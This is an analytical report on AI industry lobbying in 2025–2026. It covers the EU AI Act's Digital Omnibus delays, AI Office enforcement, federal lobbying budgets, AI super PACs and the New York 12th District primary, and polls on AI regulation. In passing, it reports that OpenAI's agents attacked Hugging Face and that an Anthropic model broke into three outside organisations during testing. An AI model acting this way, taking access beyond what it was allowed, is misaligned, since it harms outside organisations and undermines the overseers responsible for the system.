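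The US government also pressed for a delay. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the White House threatened tariffs against countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the code in April. The letter also asked for a pause in implementing the Act.

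The Commission refused a general delay in July 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. But in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would postpone the rules for high-risk systems. National governments gave their final approval on June 29, 2026, according to a Council of the EU press release, and the amendments took effect in July.

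| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| New general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models on sale before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
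| Ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent | No such rule | December 2, 2026 |

The companies gained 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and a year for those built into products. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed, although several groups had kept asking for this. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper in the German lobbying register, proposed pausing those duties until at least August 2028. The German internet association eco also asked for them to be delayed. The trade association CCIA complained that the Commission's proposal had not raised the "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews.

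The final law granted one smaller request by setting fixed start dates for the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on its own later decision, and KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) objected that companies could not plan around that. The statement came out on March 13, 2026, the same day that national governments settled their negotiating position, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). It was probably too late to influence that position, though the association may have made the same point earlier.

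### Why high-risk rules moved and frontier duties did not

The successful argument for a delay was about readiness, which the Commission could check. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and member states were late in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had reported setting up a central contact point, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission attributed the delay to slow implementation by member states and companies' need for time.

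This argument was much weaker for general-purpose models once the code existed. Companies could no longer say they did not know what the law expected, especially after most of the leading developers had signed. One EU office enforces these rules, so a delay in Poland or Italy does not affect enforcement. The duties also applied already by November 2025, and legislators usually find it easier to postpone a future rule than to suspend a current one.

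The broader claims about innovation and competitiveness supported both requests equally, so they cannot explain why only one succeeded. But they may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act. In early 2025 the Commission had also abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI claim compensation. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the directive an early casualty of the drive to deregulate.

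Safety incidents do little to explain why the frontier duties survived. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, after governments had approved the Omnibus. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, early enough to affect the outcome, but the Commission's proposal had already left the duties unchanged.

### Enforcement by December 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and restrict access to them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, 3% would be almost $2 billion, while the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

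The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they went to developers generally, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

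By October officials were asking OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about a model that had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

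On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lobbyists failed to postpone the frontier duties, but those duties could be much narrower than they look if the research exemption covers such tests.

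Limited staff could also weaken enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

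### National champions and home governments

In the American state contests, companies lobbied mostly through trade associations and investors. In Brussels, some of them also had the support of national governments. Mistral needed to persuade only France to gain an ally with a vote on the law, while a start-up lobbying in Sacramento has no comparable ally. The French and German governments could hope that light regulation would help their own companies catch up with American rivals, so the innovation argument appealed to them more than it would to a neutral legislator.

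This support was strongest when a rule seemed likely to hurt domestic companies. The 2023 paper defended developers in France and Germany, and the Omnibus relieved carmakers, manufacturers and other European businesses that use AI. By 2026 the duties for the strongest models fell mainly on American companies, so European governments had less reason to push for their removal. This explanation is an inference from who benefited, and the governments have not given it themselves.

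Domestic industry can also gain access through appointments. In June 2026 the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for industrial AI, and the Ombudsman later opened an inquiry into the appointment. Campaigners quoted in Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* object to Snabe's board positions and shares in AI companies. The appointment came too late to have shaped the Omnibus.

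American developers had the support of a much more powerful government, but its demands did not always match theirs. The US Mission opposed the code in April 2025, and three months later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft began agreeing to sign it. US threats may have helped to soften the code or bring about the Omnibus, but they failed to stop the duties that mattered most to frontier developers. The US government's support for developers could weaken after the November 2026 elections. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, now sees a chance to discuss global AI rules with a Democratic Congress, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

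## Lobbying budgets and election spending

OpenAI and Anthropic set records for federal lobbying in 2026, and super PACs devoted to AI took part in their first national election. The sums are fairly easy to find in public filings, but what effect the spending had is much harder to determine.

### Whether money changes policy

Political scientists have found a weak link between lobbying money and policy results. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues took a roughly random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and followed them for up to four years. Policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues by the end, and the side with more money was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted. One reason is that most coalitions contain both rich and poor groups, so the two sides' resources are often more evenly matched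 than those of their largest members. Another is that existing policy already reflects powerful groups' past victories, and these groups spend much of their money defending it.

The status quo has an advantage in Congress, which helps opponents of a federal AI safety law. The same advantage works against supporters of federal preemption, who need Congress to pass a bill, and it now protects the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

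Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) explains why companies often lose even when they all agree. Smith used about four decades of US Chamber of Commerce positions to identify issues on which business was united. These tended to be prominent, partisan issues that voters cared about, so legislators mostly followed public opinion and election results. A company may do better on a technical point that few voters notice. The disputes over state AI laws fit this pattern. Legislators narrowed the definition of a reportable incident with little publicity, while the proposed moratorium on state laws drew public attention and failed.

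### Federal lobbying by AI companies

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI spent just under $3 million, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years earlier.

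The table gives approximate totals for the first half of 2026. The Meta figure is calculated from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, and the rest come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

| Company | January to June 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $13 million | Down 15% from the first quarter to the second |
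| Google | $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Almost three times the year before |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Almost twice the year before |

Meta again spent the most on lobbying of the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). According to POGO, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier.

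Different counts of the same filings do not always agree. POGO's figure was 23% above its second-quarter total, which implies a total of about $6.1 million for that quarter. Stan's second-quarter figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. For 2025, Issue One counted $16.62 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Raw Story, while Bloomberg counted $13.1 million. The counts may treat subsidiaries or payments to outside lobbying firms differently. Outside firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, much of it from clients that do not develop frontier models.

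These companies spend very little on lobbying relative to their revenue. Anthropic's lobbying spending for the first half of 2026 was less than half an hour of revenue at its August rate. Even so, six companies, including Nvidia, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, by Issue One's count.

These totals are a poor measure of pressure against safety laws. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence contracts, among other subjects. Companies also lobbied on opposite sides of the moratorium, so a combined total includes spending both for and against it. And companies usually lobby harder when a law threatens them, so big spenders could lose more often than small ones even if lobbying always helped.

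### Fairshake and what crypto obtained

AI investors took their election strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and by Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake built up a very large fund, gave money to allies in both parties and attacked candidates who wanted strict crypto rules. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) lists three of its targets in the 2024 elections, all of whom lost. Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman.

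Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, and made progress on a broader bill that major crypto companies wanted, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Fairshake was not solely responsible, because voters in 2024 also elected a president who had promised to help the industry. But Brown's defeat probably made other legislators more careful, since he had chaired the Senate Banking Committee.

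Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although crypto groups spent $64 million against him, 60% more than in 2024. He ran in the same state both times, so the different results suggest that the national mood mattered more than the advertising in at least one of the two elections.

Piper argues that the strategy worked for crypto because most voters weren't paying attention to crypto, whereas they increasingly care about AI. Smith makes a similar point about prominent issues. Super PACs can partly avoid this problem by advertising about something else. Fortune (2026) reports that before the Illinois primaries in March 2026, crypto and AI groups ran advertisements that mostly promised to fight President Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries. But their spending still became an issue in the primaries, and Juliana Stratton won the Democratic Senate nomination even though Fairshake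 spent more than $10 million against her.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It advocates light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws, and it has separate super PACs to support Republicans and Democrats. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among the other main donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

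Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. The group wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws. Like its opponent, it has an arm for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the group's nonprofit, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC.

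The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC found that both support some safeguards, including protections for children. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said that preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive rules. Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that the group spend it on public education about AI policy and not on elections. Such a condition may have little effect, because a nonprofit that already planned to spend $20 million on education can use the donation for that and spend its own $20 million on elections. Carson told Newsday that the group had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic contributed, so it had other money to use. Between April and June, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its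 super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action does not name its donors, so outsiders can't trace the money any further.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

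Meta put $45 million into one of its super PACs, which fights state AI bills, and $65 million into two others, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms.

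### The New York 12th District primary

Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran in 2026 for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that whoever won the party's primary was almost certain to win the seat. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to stop him because of his work on the bill, and to oppose like-minded candidates across the country.

The network kept attacking Bores even after it accepted the final RAISE Act. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded were trying to send Bores to Congress. Bores's rivals took up the argument. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the contest was about whether to regulate powerful companies, and that teachers and technology workers also supported him.

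Leading the Future spent slightly more than $8 million against him. Estimates of the spending in his favour range from $13 million to $19 million, mainly because they cover different groups:

- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's share at roughly $13 million. This fits the $21.3 million that Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted for the two networks together, for and against.
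- Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gives more than $18 million for all the super PACs that wanted strict AI rules, including about $12 million from Public First.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million for a similar set of groups.

Stan's figure of about $15 million for Public First alone is harder to reconcile with the others. By the broadest count, the two sides spent $27 million on one House primary, nearly five times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

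On June 23 Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Carson had said before the vote that Public First would "win either way".

The two sides disagree about whether the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He also pointed out that the network did not celebrate Bores's defeat. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Politico that supporters of regulation were making excuses for an embarrassing loss.

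The advertisements may have lost Bores votes even if the attack as a whole helped him. The attack made Bores, a state legislator, nationally known and brought him donors. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million, said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats". More than twice as much money went toward supporting Bores as opposing him, so he may well have finished closer to Lasher than he would have if Leading the Future had ignored him. Calvin's polling comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because many candidates have low support early in a crowded race and gain votes as voters decide.

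Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, supported him, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favourite.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted when Bores lost, but it gained little on policy. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested the group might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher's position on data centres could do the industry more harm. Public First lost a candidate who could have drawn on experience to write federal bills, and a member of Congress who votes the same way may not fully replace that experience.

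### Why the spending totals differ

News reports gave very different figures for AI money in the 2026 elections, and they did not all cover the same spending. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) counted spending up to mid-August, while *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) combined the crypto and AI industries.

| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
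| $44 million | CNBC | The two largest AI groups, to the end of June |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | The same two networks, primaries only |
| $55.5 million | Jenkins | All AI-focused PACs in federal races, to mid-August |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, whole election |
| More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Donations, including to nonprofits, by September |
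| $250 million | White | Crypto and AI super PACs together |

These figures are mostly consistent. White puts crypto's share at $170 million, leaving about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million in Stan's article. The gap between $180 million in donations and $79 million in spending is unsurprising, because groups kept some of the money and spent some on state races or on campaigns that did not support a candidate.

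Claims about money raised vary more. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June Politico put the network's total at more than $75 million. The larger number may include pledges and money held by related nonprofits, neither of which would appear in a super PAC's own filings.

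### The general election

After spending heavily in the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided the November races that would decide control of Congress. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left over.

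The network's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the day after the election, put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, possibly because some late spending was missing.

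The other results were mixed, and some of the money came from outside the two main networks:

- Michigan Senate: Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million supporting Mike Rogers, who lost.
- Maine Senate: the same group spent $810,000 supporting Susan Collins, who lost.
- Alabama's 2nd District: Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques in the Republican primary. He lost in November.
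- Colorado's 8th District: Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a supporter of AI regulation.

White also found that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called, spending $74.7 million on the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence of how AI groups performed.

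The results suggest that a few million dollars could not overcome a national swing. Democrats won control of both chambers, and in the closest races most Republicans supported by either network lost. Graham might have lost regardless of who funded her. Public First therefore overstated the results when it described them as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

Observers told Sledge that the networks stayed away from contested races because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future may also have had a tactical reason. Spending heavily in the races that decide control of Congress makes an enemy of one party, and preemption needs votes from both, so backing likely winners carries less risk.

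In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The admission is notable because OpenAI's president had helped pay for much of it, but Altman also had a reason to distance the company from an unpopular campaign. Preemption, the network's main goal, was no closer after the election, when the sponsors of the leading House bill revised it to keep stronger state laws.

### 25 primary wins among 28 candidates

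By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and two were still awaiting theirs. Only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost. This record is less impressive because, as Kovacevich noted, AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

Suppose, using invented odds, that 20 of the 26 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning without any help, and the other six each had a 60% chance. The expected number of wins without the money is:

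20 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.60 = 23.2

The network would then have gained fewer than two seats. Even that could be luck, because at these odds the candidates would win at least 25 races without help about one time in six. Fairshake's actual record in 2026 illustrates the problem. By White's count, it won 91% of its races overall, including all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

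Primaries in safe districts can be an exception, because the nominee usually wins the seat and there may be no incumbent. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Leading the Future won its first three Republican primaries, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, after spending at least $500,000 on each. Money may well have mattered there. But in the next group of three, President Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates, according to Fox News. The North Carolina winner was apparently Laurie Buckhout, who lost in November even though Axios had described the seats as Republican.

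Winning a seat changes policy only if the other candidate would have voted differently. We can estimate the effect of supporting a candidate on a particular bill as follows:

votes gained = increase in chance of winning × chance that the rivals would vote differently

If advertising raises a candidate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and there is a 50% chance that the two rivals would vote differently on preemption, the network gains 0.05 of a vote on average. Across 28 such races, it would gain 1.4 votes in the 435-member House. If all 28 seats were safe, and advertising added only half a percentage point in each, it would gain 0.07 of a vote. In New York, the effect on votes for AI safety rules may have been close to zero, because Lasher and Bores had similar positions.

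This calculation leaves out legislators' gratitude to donors. A legislator who would have won easily might still return a donor's calls or support a little-noticed amendment, which could be worth more to the donor than the seat. To test for this, we would need to compare votes on AI bills by supported and unsupported legislators who previously held similar views. That comparison is not yet possible for many of the newcomers, who will not take office until January 2027.

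### Deterring other legislators

Attacking one candidate can also frighten others. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians", and Bores warned that the spending would discourage legislators from regulating AI. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* quotes a warning that in many cases "it is going to be easier to say nothing".

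A super PAC can deter safety legislation by threatening only a few legislators. At $8 million per campaign, a $100 million fund could pay for about 12 attacks like the one on Bores. But a serious safety bill may depend on one or two sponsors, who know that they would be the first targets. If a sponsor stays silent for that reason, the bill is never introduced, and the super PAC's success doesn't appear in any lobbying report.

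Some evidence suggests the threat had limited effect. Illinois senators approved compulsory audits almost unanimously in May 2026, during the campaign against Bores. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate primary the same day that Bores lost. A month later, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. However, these examples include only people who were not deterred, and joining a nearly unanimous vote is much less risky for a legislator than sponsoring a bill alone.

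The size of the response to the Bores attack probably weakened the threat too. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Future targets couldn't be sure of getting similar help. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. Public First's nonprofit may have had much more.

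A better test of deterrence would count the legislators who sponsored AI safety bills before and after November 2025, when the threat against Bores became public, and compare the change with the trend for a subject on which no super PAC was threatening legislators. This test could still miss some deterrence, because the AI incidents of 2026 gave legislators new reasons to act, and the number of bills could have risen even if some potential sponsors held back.

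## Polls and tests of arguments

Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules for AI, and they mostly keep that view when a pollster reads them the arguments against. The warning about China changes more minds than the other arguments, though supporters of rules usually still outnumber opponents after hearing it. Few people choose a candidate because of AI, however, so lawmakers can often disagree with the majority without losing many votes.

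### Support for rules and a slower pace

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports almost the same overall share for February.

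The table also includes three polls about rules for AI: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
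| Labow (AP-NORC), September 2026 | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
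| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Should the government keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% speed |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

The share of people who thought AI was moving too quickly barely changed between February and September, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Most people who could be persuaded that AI was moving too quickly may already have thought so.

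These questions are too general to show support for any particular law. The Gallup poll did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. But 72% of its respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts and 21% included AI companies. The outside audits that trade associations opposed in Illinois are therefore close to what the public says it wants.

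Companies also start with little credibility. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Opponents of regulation will probably find the public more receptive to the argument that officials would write bad rules than to the argument that companies can regulate themselves.

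### Two polls on SB 1047

Two polls of Californians on SB 1047 were taken a month apart in the summer of 2024. One found that they supported the bill by 59% to 20%, and the other that they opposed it by 46% to 28%.

The first poll was the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which polled 1,000 Californians on July 9. The institute advocates oversight of AI and wants to "gauge and shape public opinion". The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the second, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which polled 1,005 likely voters from August 9 to 12.

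| | AI Policy Institute, July | Rosenblatt, August |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests, and create liability for catastrophic harm if developers "did not take appropriate precautions" | Create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" |
| Who would have to comply | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" |
| Fines | Not mentioned | Potentially "tens of millions of dollars" for not following "orders from state bureaucrats" |
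| Argument for the bill | AI could aid cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons | None |
| Arguments against | Harm to innovation, "fear mongering", red tape, companies leaving, burdens on small and open-source developers | Companies leaving and taking investment and jobs with them |
| Result | 59% support, 20% oppose, 22% not sure | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |

Both questions included a warning that companies might leave California, so that warning cannot explain the difference. The new agency probably explains only a little of it. When the institute asked about the agency separately, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it, though most other parts of the bill did better.

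That leaves the fines on small start-ups and the lack of a stated reason for the law. Rosenblatt's question didn't mention that the bill was about safety, so respondents had a cost to consider but no benefit of the bill to weigh against it. An earlier question also included the statement that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

The American Prospect pointed out that the claim about start-ups was misleading because of the bill's $100 million threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the points that opponents got wrong. The Chamber replied that its question came from the bill's language on penalties. The agency was still in the bill when Rosenblatt did his fieldwork, but Senator Wiener removed it a few days later.

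The institute's wording also favored the bill. Few people want to excuse a company that causes a catastrophe after failing to take appropriate precautions, and the main question didn't mention the new agency. But the question did include the opponents' case, including their charge of fear-mongering. When asked which side's arguments they agreed with more, 57% of respondents chose the supporters' and 16% chose the opponents'.

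A third poll is better evidence than either, because a critic of the bill, Dean Ball, wrote the questions with the AI Policy Institute's director. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* surveyed 1,018 likely voters on September 13–14. The main question mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It first presented the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source developers. 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

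Even this support was for a description that many respondents had probably never heard before. In the July poll, 59% supported the bill but only 47% thought their legislators should vote for it, and 38% were unsure.

The polls also differed in their samples, dates and answer choices, so comparing them is not an experiment. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a later AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, shows the effect of wording within a single sample. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The survey's highest figure, 86% for a guaranteed "off switch", comes from an agree-or-disagree statement, and respondents tend to agree with such statements regardless of content.

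Polls like these are partly meant for legislators. The Chamber got its result into a Politico newsletter just before the final votes on SB 1047, but at first did not publish the full question. Wiener said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The legislature still passed the bill, and the governor then vetoed it despite the institute's poll.

### The patchwork argument

Rosenblatt also asked which level of government could best handle policies for safe AI, and 51% said federal while 25% said state. This does not necessarily show support for preemption, because a person can prefer a federal law and still want the states to act until there is one.

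Later questions separated the two. In the poll written with Ball, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal regulation, to avoid "a patchwork of confusing and innovation-deterring state laws" in the poll report's words. The June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute offered three choices:

- Let states regulate until Congress passes a law: 50%
- Let states set their own rules indefinitely: 20%
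- Bar states from regulating AI: 16%

Only 20% of Republicans chose to bar the states. The institute recruited people from online panels that anyone could join, which is less reliable than AP-NORC's random sampling. Even with an error of several points, the first answer would still be well ahead.

Other polls on preemption also come from its opponents. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) appeared while the group was urging the Senate to drop the ten-year moratorium. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* cites a poll in which 90% of respondents would put protecting children from chatbots ahead of "advancing and subsidizing the AI industry". Few people would choose a subsidy for an industry over children's safety, so this result is weak evidence of what the public thinks about preemption.

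### The China argument

Most Americans want both safety rules and a technological lead. In the Gallup poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, yet 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

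Support for regulation looks weaker when a poll question links it to China taking the lead. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), from March, asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or "imposing strict government regulations that might allow countries like China" to take the lead. Of those surveyed, 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% were not sure.

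*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported that a survey of 2,702 registered voters a month later found a majority for stricter rules even if China might take the lead. This is compatible with the March poll, in which 57% of people who picked a side thought limited regulation was the bigger risk (43 ÷ 76).

America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. The shift would probably be smaller in a real campaign, where people would also hear a reply. Repeating the question after an argument also hints to respondents that the pollster expects a different answer.

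### Randomised experiments

An experiment can isolate an argument's effect by randomly assigning who reads it. Few studies have tested arguments about AI regulation this way.

The largest recent survey tested features of rules instead of arguments. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then chose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

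Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (about 56% versus 44%). The other two features had about a quarter as much effect. Americans also preferred government authority to company authority.

The 12-point gap is much smaller than Gallup's (80% to 9%), mainly because respondents were weighing three features at once rather than one. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results are only indirect evidence of opinion on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

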